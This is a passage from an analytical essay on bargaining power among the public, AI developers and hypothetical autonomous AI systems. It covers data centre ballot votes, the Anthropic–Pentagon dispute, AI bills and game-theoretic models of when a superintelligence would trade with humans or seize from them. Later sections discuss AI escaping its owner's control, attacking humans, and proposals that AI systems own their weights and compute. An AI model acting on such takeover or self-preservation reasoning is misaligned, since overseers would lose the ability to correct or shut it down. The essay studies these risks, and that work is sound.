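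The main objection is that models may come to need less human data. If the developer could gain 80 by generating artificial cases, the real records would add only 20, and the hospitals would get 10 even if they bargained together. Artificial data already works well in programming and mathematics, but developers cannot generate tomorrow's news or the symptoms of a new disease. Producers of fresh or specialised information should therefore keep their leverage longer than people whose old writing every developer already has.

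How much developers have to pay authors depends heavily on the law. In the largest payment so far, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of a large group) by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, which needs no permission. The authors' leverage came from the piracy, so a developer that buys one copy of each book can avoid paying anything more.

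### Sites and electricity

Developers need more land and grid connections as their demand for computing grows rapidly, and they cannot generate either with a model. Local residents have begun to refuse data centres. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres on 3 November 2026. They opposed data centres in every vote except the one in Harwood, North Dakota.

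Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and Piqua and four others banned all data centres. Illinois had seven measures, some of them only advisory.

Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so these places do not represent the whole country. But opposition is broader than the ballots show. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in the state after making the issue central to his campaign.

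Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, and Trapnell adds worries about water, noise and land. The votes therefore do not necessarily show that people want to limit developers' power. A developer that paid for its own electricity supply and built a quieter facility might win many of these voters over. The towns would still get a better deal because they had been willing to refuse.

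One town has little leverage if the next town will accept the project. Suppose a data centre would be worth 100 to a developer in one town and 95 in another. If the first town refuses, the developer loses only 5, so the town cannot bargain for more than that. If the whole state refuses and the best site elsewhere is worth 60, the developer loses 40, and the state can bargain for up to that amount. State politics may therefore matter more than the local bans. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas's newly elected senator, James Talarico, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, an exemption that may soon cost $3.3 billion. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called during her campaign for a halt to data centre construction until the legislature could pass restrictions.

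A town also keeps some leverage after construction, because the company cannot move the building. The hold-up problem then favours the town, and a developer that expects this will demand a long tax agreement before it builds. Bans, however, apply mainly to new projects, so they make existing data centres scarcer and more valuable. If bans spread, they could slow the whole industry while helping the developers that already have the most computing power.

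### Anthropic and the Department of War

Governments can pressure developers as well as refuse to buy from them. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, tried to force Anthropic to accept its terms. This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers are gaining power over everyone else, because the state was pressuring the developer.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

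That autumn the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The department held that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and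 the second that it was essential to it. They were still consistent as bargaining tactics, because both gave Anthropic a reason to agree.

The only threat Anthropic made was to give up the contract, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Dario Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

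The contract itself was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Unlike an ordinary customer, the government could scare away other customers as well as withdraw its own money.

The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing, and seemed to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

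Employees at Google and OpenAI had tried to prevent this. In an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, they asked both companies to refuse the same two uses, which would have left the department with fewer alternatives. The letter was an attempt at the fourth of Emerson's balancing operations, in which weaker parties combine. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total eventually reached nearly 900.

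The letter did not stop OpenAI. Signing a letter puts little pressure on an employer unless the people who sign might leave, and these signatories were a small fraction of the two workforces, whereas nearly everyone at OpenAI had threatened to leave in 2023. In April more than 560 Google employees asked their company to refuse classified military work altogether, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google was reportedly close to a deal without the protections Anthropic had wanted.

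The courts have reached opposite conclusions, partly because Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws. In March, Lin suspended the measures before her, and on 27 August she struck them down. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

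In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority also accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

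On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ruling also worries other companies. The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widens what can count as a supply chain risk.

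Anthropic has held out without collapsing. It warned in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but investors paid a record sum for its shares in November. Lin's injunction had prevented much of the damage. A company without the money for two lawsuits, or in a country with weaker courts, might have had to accept the terms.

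The department was able to carry out its threat because it could replace Claude. MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of the transition by June. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes that it planned to finish by 30 September, seven months after the president's order. If one developer moved far ahead of its rivals, the military would lose much more by replacing its model, and a threat to do so would be less credible. There are already signs of this. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. White House officials were soon discussing ways to work with the company, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use the model.

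So a state can still overpower a leading developer, at least while it has other suppliers. But the public does not always share the state's leverage. Here, officials used it to remove a limit on the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth reasonably objected that voters never elected the executives who wrote that limit. Yet without it, people would have to rely on officials' restraint and on existing law, which Anthropic considered out of date. Congress could settle the question by deciding which military and surveillance uses to forbid.

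### The bills before Congress

Legislatures can decide whether AI developers are allowed to operate, and AI progress doesn't directly take that authority away. But it can make legislatures more reluctant to use it, because restricting a technology does more harm once hospitals and armies rely on it.

By 4 December 2026 members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they demand:

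- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

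The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change the public's bargaining position. Unlike METR's staff, government evaluators would not need a developer's invitation, and liability would let people demand compensation without having negotiated for it. But most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go much further by outlawing superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. None of these proposals has become law.

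### Whether correction can keep up

The history of regulation gives reasons to expect a long wait, with some exceptions.

| Case | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up of Standard Oil | Government sues, November 1906 | Supreme Court orders break-up, May 1911 | 4½ years |
| Break-up of AT&T | Government sues, November 1974 | Break-up takes effect, January 1984 | 9 years |
| US law on company accounts (Sarbanes–Oxley) | Enron goes bankrupt, December 2001 | President signs law, July 2002 | 8 months |
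| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Commission proposes it, January 2012 | Law applies, May 2018 | 6 years 4 months |
| EU AI Act | Commission proposes it, April 2021 | Law enters into force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |

The table understates some of these delays. Congress passed the law used against Standard Oil in 1890, but the government didn't sue the company under it until 16 years later. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double about 11 times in the time the EU needed for its AI Act. A law written for one year's models could therefore apply to very different ones.

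Governments move faster after a scandal, as they did after Enron, and faster still when they already have the authority to act. Italy's data protection regulator used the GDPR to block ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. OpenAI made changes, and the service returned within a month. Congress can issue subpoenas without passing a law, and after the Democrats' midterm victory, Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). A regulator with standing powers would also shorten the delay between a scandal and the government's response, which is a good argument for creating one before people agree on exactly what it should forbid.

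When the correction begins can matter more than how long it takes. Suppose each round lasts a year in Fearon's example with b at 1.5. A six-year delay from an even start lets the developer's share rise only from 0.50 to about 0.55. If the public waits 20 years, the developer already has 0.69, and by the end of another six-year delay the public has surrendered everything. Because the developer's early demands are small in this example, the public has the least obvious reason to act early, when acting would be easiest.

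A simulation posted on an online forum in 2026 estimates when the public could lose its chance to limit AI companies' power. It assumes that people take about 18 months to recognise mass unemployment as a political problem, and that legislation takes another two and a half years. In the simulation, companies' growing political influence also weakens any laws that pass. In the base case, the chance to intervene ends in about 2027. AI companies reach 60% of power between 2031 and 2041, depending on how quickly AI replaces workers.

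These dates follow from parameters the author chose, including the 60% threshold. In the simulation, a law's practical effect is its strength multiplied by the fraction that companies have failed to undermine. A law with a strength of 0.8 has an effect of 0.08 if companies undermine 90% of it, but 0.4 if they undermine half. The author based the growth in companies' ability to undermine laws on lobbying budgets, which had risen quickly from a low starting point, and acknowledged that this was the least well-supported part of the model. The simulation also treats rival developers as roughly one bloc.

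It is still plausible that delays and political influence make each other worse. If companies can weaken a law more easily each year, a late law has to be stronger to achieve the same result. But the simulation also assumes that the public reacts only after AI has visibly put people out of work. In November, voters in dozens of American towns acted before that had happened, because they worried about their electricity bills.

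## When the AI systems themselves are the other party

In every bargain so far, people have controlled the AI. If a developer abuses its position, governments can tax its owners, people can sue its executives, employees can walk out, and voters can replace the politicians who regulate it. None of these checks would work against an AI system that pursued its own aims and dealt with humans as a separate party.

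No AI system is a separate party today. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* explains that AI systems are legally property, so they own nothing, cannot make enforceable contracts and have no right to refuse work. An AI could become a separate party if it escaped its owner's control or if a legislature gave it legal standing. A court could not usefully fine an escaped AI that owned nothing, and threatening to switch it off might not help either. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI whose aims conflict with its owner's already expects to be switched off or retrained, so the threat adds little.

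An AI might also need less from people than a company does. A company's executives need food, doctors and police, while an AI needs chips, electricity and maintenance, all of which humans supply for now. Dwarkesh Patel writes in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that humans start with "literally all the stuff", including the physical labour that the first such systems would struggle to do. This gives humans a strong bargaining position at first, but it weakens each time AI systems learn to supply one of these things without help.

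### Trade or take

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks when a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would trade with people rather than take what it wants. In his example, the AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. If it steals, humans decide whether to punish it, for example by cutting its electricity. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, next best if it trades, and worst if humans punish it.

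An AI will trade with humans rather than steal from them only if it expects them to punish theft, and they will punish it only if doing so harms them less than putting up with it. Suppose the theft would do humans 10 units of harm and punishing it would do them 6. They would punish the AI, which foresees this and trades. If a stronger AI could fight back hard enough to raise the harm from punishment to 12, humans would put up with the theft, so the AI would steal.

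Beyond that point the AI has no reason to pay for zinc, but it may not take everything. If people can flee to a rival superintelligence, taking too much would drive them away. If they cannot flee, it would leave them little reason to produce more. Either way, the AI would get a large amount, S, in the first round and a small amount, s, in every later one. By taking a moderate amount it would get T in every round. It holds back if

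δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is again the weight given to the next round. If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, δ has to be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan. He calls the result a "rational autocrat", which taxes its subjects without ruining them.

In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has only one chance to take anything. People could respond by producing just enough to live on, leaving little to steal. An AI that wanted more would have to pay in advance. It would do this if β ≥ I/E, where E is what trade is worth to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring humans, and β is the weight it gives to goods that arrive later. With E at 5 and I at 3, β has to be at least 0.6. But the AI in this game cannot force anyone to work. Thompson considers enslavement separately, and argues that a patient AI would still keep its slaves healthy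 and educated if that made them more productive.

He concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot flee, and the AI is impatient. By assuming that s is smaller than T, he rules out a fourth danger, that the AI could gain more by seizing the mines than by taxing the people who run them. If robots raised s to 5, the condition would require δ to be at least 1.2, but δ cannot exceed 1. Even the most patient AI would then take everything, and a patient AI would have more reason than an impatient one to spend years developing the robots.

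Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests people could pay it to stop, but they would seem to have no way to pay if they owned nothing it wanted.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

Thompson expects human work to stay valuable because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which energy is the only cost.

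| | Energy to make a hamburger | Energy to make a cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI uses far less energy than the human to make either a hamburger or a video. But a video takes the AI as much energy as four hamburgers, while it takes the human only as much as one. Suppose the human makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers made by the AI. The human gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both would still gain from this trade if the AI became a thousand times more efficient at both tasks.

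Any price between one and four hamburgers leaves both the human and the AI better off. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that comparative advantage does not determine how they share the gain. An AI that bargained better could push the price towards one hamburger, where the human gains almost nothing.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it would protect anyone. He points out that it did not save horses when cars arrived, because a horse's work is not always worth the hay it needs to live. It also did not guarantee that Europeans would trade with Native Americans, whose land could be worth more to the Europeans than their labour.

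Both problems appear in the example once it includes the human's energy supply. The swap saves the AI 10 joules, but if it took the 10,000 joules that the human spends on her video, it could make 500 videos itself. If she had to buy that energy, her work could never pay for it. The AI could outbid her because it could turn the same energy into 2,000 hamburgers, while she would earn at most four.

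She could still do well if she owns the energy and the AI respects her ownership, because she can sell it for far more than she could earn by working. Her safety therefore depends on her property rights, which the theorem assumes. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that the economist David Ricardo's original argument compared trade with self-sufficiency. It applies only to parties that own themselves and can refuse to trade, whereas someone facing a conqueror may die if they refuse.

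An AI that did not care about people might refuse them even a tiny share of its resources. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that collects all the Sun's energy. To let through the sunlight that reaches Earth, it would have to give up less than a billionth of that energy, which is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford this, but he would not pay $77 for a cookie he could buy for less elsewhere.

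Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about trade, but they accept that it depends on which resource is scarcest for the AI. If chips are scarcest, the AI gains by hiring people to look after its servers, because people do not need chips to live. If energy is scarcest, people use up the resource the AI most needs, and it does better to let them starve.

People might earn very little even in a peaceful economy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a growth model in which wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. It argues that people could keep doing some physical work for a long time if robots need a lot of computing power to do it.

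Yudkowsky is right that comparative advantage guarantees neither a living wage nor peaceful trade. But his argument doesn't settle whether an AI would seize people's property, because doing so might be risky or take a lot of resources. Some researchers want to use the law to make peace more attractive.

### Legal freedoms as part of the bargain

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed, as companies can. Because of the commitment problem, humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, since an attack might leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a trade of some computing power for a vaccine.

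In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If they ignore each other, each gets 3,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Contracts let the two sides trade repeatedly, with each trade worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it could from a successful surprise attack.

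That total ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades, but an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1−δ), where δ is the discount factor per trade. If δ is 0.999, that is 3,000, and attacking is better. Peace is worth more only if δ exceeds 0.9994. An AI that discounted the future by 5% a year would need about 86 trades a year to reach that threshold. Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome, so each side has to trust the other to keep the peace.

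In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a reason for peace between humans and AI systems that would hold even if human work became worthless. The other 49 American states could seize Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, but everyone else would then worry that their own wealth might be seized next. AI systems that relied on the same property laws as humans would have a similar reason not to rob humans.

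Assadi accepts that this fails if a single AI becomes dominant, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they can rob humans without endangering their own property. In January 2026 he put the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5–10%. METR's later evidence of faster progress at Anthropic makes that estimate harder to defend, but it does not show that progress will become explosive.

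Advocates disagree about how far the rights should go. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to self-improvement, unrestricted copying and comprehensive privacy. They also suggest forbidding AI systems to invest in weapons or political influence. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law would let people switch off a dangerous AI even if it had rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing power they need to exist, so humans would lose one of the most important things they can withhold.

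A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein replied that this depends partly on whether humans keep an absolute, or at least a comparative, advantage in producing something. But an AI that receives computing power for its work may become stronger with every contract, as a state does when it gains territory in Fearon's model. Salib and Goldstein's game doesn't include this effect, because the reward for attacking stays at 5,000 however much the AI has earned.

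They acknowledge that rights would increase the risk if a moderately powerful AI used them to become so strong that it could fight humans without risk and would gain nothing from trading with them. They still favour rights because they expect such an AI to attack anyway if it has none. Their case depends heavily on that expectation. If humans could control the AI by monitoring it and restricting its access, granting it property would give up leverage for little in return. If they could not, rights might delay an attack, but the delay would help only if humans used it to strengthen their own position.

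Patel hopes people could eventually live on taxes paid by AI systems, much as American workers support retirees they have never met. A commenter replied that groups that lost economic power, such as Europe's aristocracy, have rarely kept political power. Workers also expect to become old themselves, whereas an AI has no prospect of becoming human.

### An AI that keeps every contract

Suppose the arrangement works, and an AI never breaks a contract, lies or uses force. It starts with 0.1% of the world's wealth. Its wealth grows by 20% a year and everyone else's by 5%. It owns about 1% after 17 years, half after 52 and 90% after 68. By then, humans are about 28 times as rich as at the start, but they own only a tenth of the world's wealth.

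Competition might prevent this. In a comment on *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a reader doubted that AI systems could earn more than subsistence wages. If anyone can run another copy of an AI, competition between the copies pushes their pay down towards the cost of running them. To keep growing so much faster than everyone else, an AI would need an advantage that others could not copy.

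If AI systems had a bargaining advantage over humans, it is not obvious that anyone would be wronged. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose most of their relative influence but keep their rights. Many European aristocrats, for example, prospered during the Industrial Revolution even as their class became less important. The essay also argues that if a human child is allowed to grow up and become powerful, a sufficiently sophisticated AI should have the same freedom.

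The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a related view of property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that if people acquire their possessions justly and exchange them voluntarily, the result is just, however unequal it is. But even Nozick held that someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if the other holes dried up through no fault of his.

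The AI's early purchases seem harmless. A farmer who sells it a field at a good price gets something she prefers to the field. Her neighbours then have one fewer person to rent land from, which hardly matters while the AI owns 1% of the land but matters much more when it owns 80%. Each seller gives up a little of the leverage that they all had together, as hospitals do when they sell their records separately.

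The case that the AI wrongs someone is strongest later, once people can no longer refuse its terms. If it owns nearly all the farms and power stations, a person's signature on a contract is poor evidence that the contract is fair. An AI that then charged as much as it could would violate Nozick's limit without breaking any agreement. If it charged a fair price out of kindness, people would live well but depend on its goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people in that position are not free, even if their master is kind.

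Humans could also have wronged one another much earlier, by giving the AI an unlimited right to own property, a decision that would bind people not yet born. Human fortunes often shrink or break up as owners die, heirs divide them and governments tax them. For an AI that never dies, the law would need a substitute, such as a limit on its holdings or a tax that rises with them. Lawmakers could include one when they first granted the rights. If they waited until the AI owned most of the economy, they might have to break the agreement that had kept the peace, and they might no longer be able to enforce the change.

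## Whether this is a distinct route to catastrophe

A public that can no longer change its terms with a stronger party may have lost its say over its own future for good. Some researchers count this among the worst things AI could bring about. To get there through bargaining alone, without a coup, a war or a rebellious AI, five things would all have to be true:

1. A few developers gain a large bargaining advantage over the public.
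2. The advantage compounds.
3. Attempts to correct it fail or come too late.
4. The public's dependence becomes close to irreversible.
5. Such dependence is a catastrophe, even if nothing else goes wrong.

The whole argument is less likely to be right than any one of its parts. If, for illustration, each of the first four premises had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 24%. At 50% each, it would be 6%. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that evidence for one step on the way to disaster does not automatically support the others. They hold that concentration of power alone is not enough to show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who claims that it would also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

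### From an advantage to lasting dependence

One objection to the first premise is that no company is nearly strong enough. Rose Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, equal to about 0.6% of world output. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that if AI stopped improving today, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range already seen in history.

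She worries about future systems that could do most human work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who attempts something on that scale has to persuade many people to take part, and some may refuse. A developer with a large enough AI workforce would need very few people. The first premise is therefore mostly a forecast. Some customers already depend heavily on one developer, but the public as a whole does not.

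The second premise could hold even if each feedback loop is too weak to make an advantage grow by itself, because the loops can strengthen one another. So far only automated research looks strong enough alone, and rivals have kept up with one another. But suppose each unit of economic advantage produces 0.6 units in the next round, and political advantage does the same. Either one alone would fade away. If each unit also produces 0.5 units of the other kind, a developer that starts with one unit of both will have 1.1 of both after one round and 1.21 after two. 80,000 Hours expects this kind of interaction, in which wealth buys political influence and political influence protects wealth. Nobody has measured how strong it is, so the example shows only that weak individual loops don't refute the premise, not that the premise is true.

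The evidence against the third premise is better. Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today. Voters and courts have also already acted against AI companies. Hadshar replies that people can resist together only if they understand what is happening. She calls the loss of that understanding epistemic interference. It could result from company secrecy, the speed of change, biased AI advisers or lobbying tailored to each legislator.

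In Hadshar's invented example, a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models produced by one company's AI predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse. Citizens ask their AI assistants, most of which run on the same two companies' models, and the assistants defend the merger. The president drops the plan. The example shows how correction could fail without anyone using force, but Hadshar acknowledges that researchers have studied this danger less than the others she describes.

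*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to a further weakness in accounts of people gradually losing power, which tend to assume that AI progress continues without interruption. A financial crash, a war or a ban could interrupt it. An interruption would help the public most if it left them with better alternatives or stronger laws. If developers came out of a two-year pause with the same customers, chips and political allies, the pause would mainly have delayed the public's loss of power.

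Permanence is harder to establish than any of this. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from their chance of ever regaining it. People with very little influence can still have a good chance of regaining it, and failing to do so within fifty years would not prove that it was impossible. Many companies and empires that once seemed permanent have since declined.

The usual reply is that AI could remove the things that normally end a regime. Rulers die, citizens strike or rebel, and foreign powers intervene. An AI government could preserve a dead ruler's aims, replace the strikers and defeat the rebels, and a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which offered funding in 2026 for work on the problem, gives similar reasons. Longview thinks it plausible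 that hard-to-reverse steps will happen within five years, but says it has no detailed forecasts.

This reply fits a dictatorship with a robot army much better than it fits a company with a strong negotiating position. A company without an army has to rely on other people needing its product. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call this technological dependency and say it arises when society cannot function without advanced AI or when the alternatives have disappeared.

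But people can depend on a technology without its owner controlling them. A city cannot do without electricity, yet a government can regulate the power company, or take it over and keep the engineers working. Dependence on an AI developer would become nearly irreversible only if governments could no longer regulate the developer or take it over, for example because the AI systems obeyed nobody outside the company, or because officials could not inspect or replace them without the company's own AI. No developer is known to be in that position, and the US government replaced Claude in its own agencies this year. Of the first four premises, the fourth has the least evidence.

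### Rich but powerless

Suppose the first four premises are true and the developers are generous. Hadshar describes an America like this in her interview. Elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, using AI systems biased towards the companies that run them. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. Most people are content because they are getting richer, but a handful of people decide the country's foreign policy and what it invests in.

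This might not be a catastrophe, and Hadshar lists several possible reasons, though without finding them especially convincing. AI could make most people better off than the richest people are today. Rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture, since regimes often do these things to protect themselves. The people in charge might be unusually competent, or might have accepted power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race.

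The present is also easy to improve on. By her figures, more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Many of them would gain a comfortable life and lose hardly any political influence, because they have so little of it now.

One reply is that the comfort might not last. If there were a 1% chance each year that the rulers stopped being generous, the chance of it happening within a century would be 63%. The public would then have no means of resisting. Hadshar gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. The 1% is invented, and the true risk could be much lower if secure rulers really are gentler. This reply also treats powerlessness as dangerous rather than bad in itself, so it gives no reason to object to rulers who stay generous for ever.

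### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit's theory of domination does give a reason. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, quotes his definition from 1996. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so with impunity and at will.
3. The interference affects certain choices that the other party is in a position to make.

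Suppose a town uses a developer's AI system to handle planning applications. If the developer could withdraw the system whenever it liked, without consequences from any court, regulator or rival supplier, it would meet all three conditions and so dominate the town, even if it had never considered withdrawing the system.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains why Pettit disregards good intentions. The slaves of a kind master are still slaves, because he could change his mind. Only an outside check on his power can free them, even if he promises to be gentle. The same applies to the developer in the earlier example that could charge 60 but charges 40 out of fairness. *Digital Domination* uses Pettit's term "antipower" for the power that the weaker side needs over those who govern its life.

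Bargaining power is different from domination, however. A famous artist can charge collectors a high price because nobody else can paint the picture, but she has no control over how they live. Likewise, a developer with a strong bargaining position would not dominate a hospital if the law guaranteed the hospital continued service at a regulated price.

Being able to choose among three developers might protect customers from domination. Critics of industrial capitalism faced a similar argument in the nineteenth century about workers, who could leave any particular boss but could not earn a living without one, because a few people owned the land and tools. On one view, the economic structure itself dominated the workers. Pettit and his ally Frank Lovett reject this because they think only agents can dominate. If they are right, competition between developers could prevent domination even when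 nobody can live without AI, whereas their critics' view implies that it would only let people choose which developer has power over them.

Pettit's theory also risks implying that domination is everywhere. The political theorist Keith Dowding pointed out that some group could always combine to stop any of us from doing almost anything. If that possibility counts as domination, everyone is always dominated, and being dominated gives them little reason to complain. Lovett answers that a group dominates only if its members are organised to act together or could do so immediately. By this standard, three rival developers that merely dislike the same tax do not dominate a legislature. They might if each knew the others would join it in threatening to cut off government services.

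A harder objection is that how people use their power seems to matter a great deal. The encyclopedia describes a thought experiment in which Columbus sails along the edge of the Americas without landing. Europeans would still have had the power to conquer the people living there, but it would be strange to call this a history of European domination. Pettit could answer that those people were still vulnerable. That may be true, but their vulnerability was a much smaller evil than the conquest.

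### When a wrong becomes a catastrophe

Domination comes in degrees, and some of it is ordinary. Millions of employees have bosses who can dismiss them at will. On Pettit's account this may wrong them, but few people would call it a catastrophe. Domination is more plausibly catastrophic if it covers nearly everyone, affects their most important choices and never ends.

Published definitions differ on whether unused power is enough for a catastrophe. Stead and Hobbs require three things: AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group severely disempowers most people, and the arrangement becomes too entrenched to contest or reverse. They write that power causes harm only once it is exercised in a way that disempowers others, so a developer that could dictate terms but never did would not meet this requirement. Longview's definition, under which a small group gains "durable control over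 the lives of everyone else", could more easily include power that is held but not used. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome if it drastically curtails humanity's potential. By their definition, even healthy and prosperous people can be disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it.

There is also disagreement about whether a slow decline can count as an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, quotes Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms can also accumulate until they cross a critical threshold. These views are closer than they seem. In Fearon's model, when the advantage compounds strongly, the public surrenders everything in a decisive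 event, but only after 25 rounds of small concessions have made that possible.

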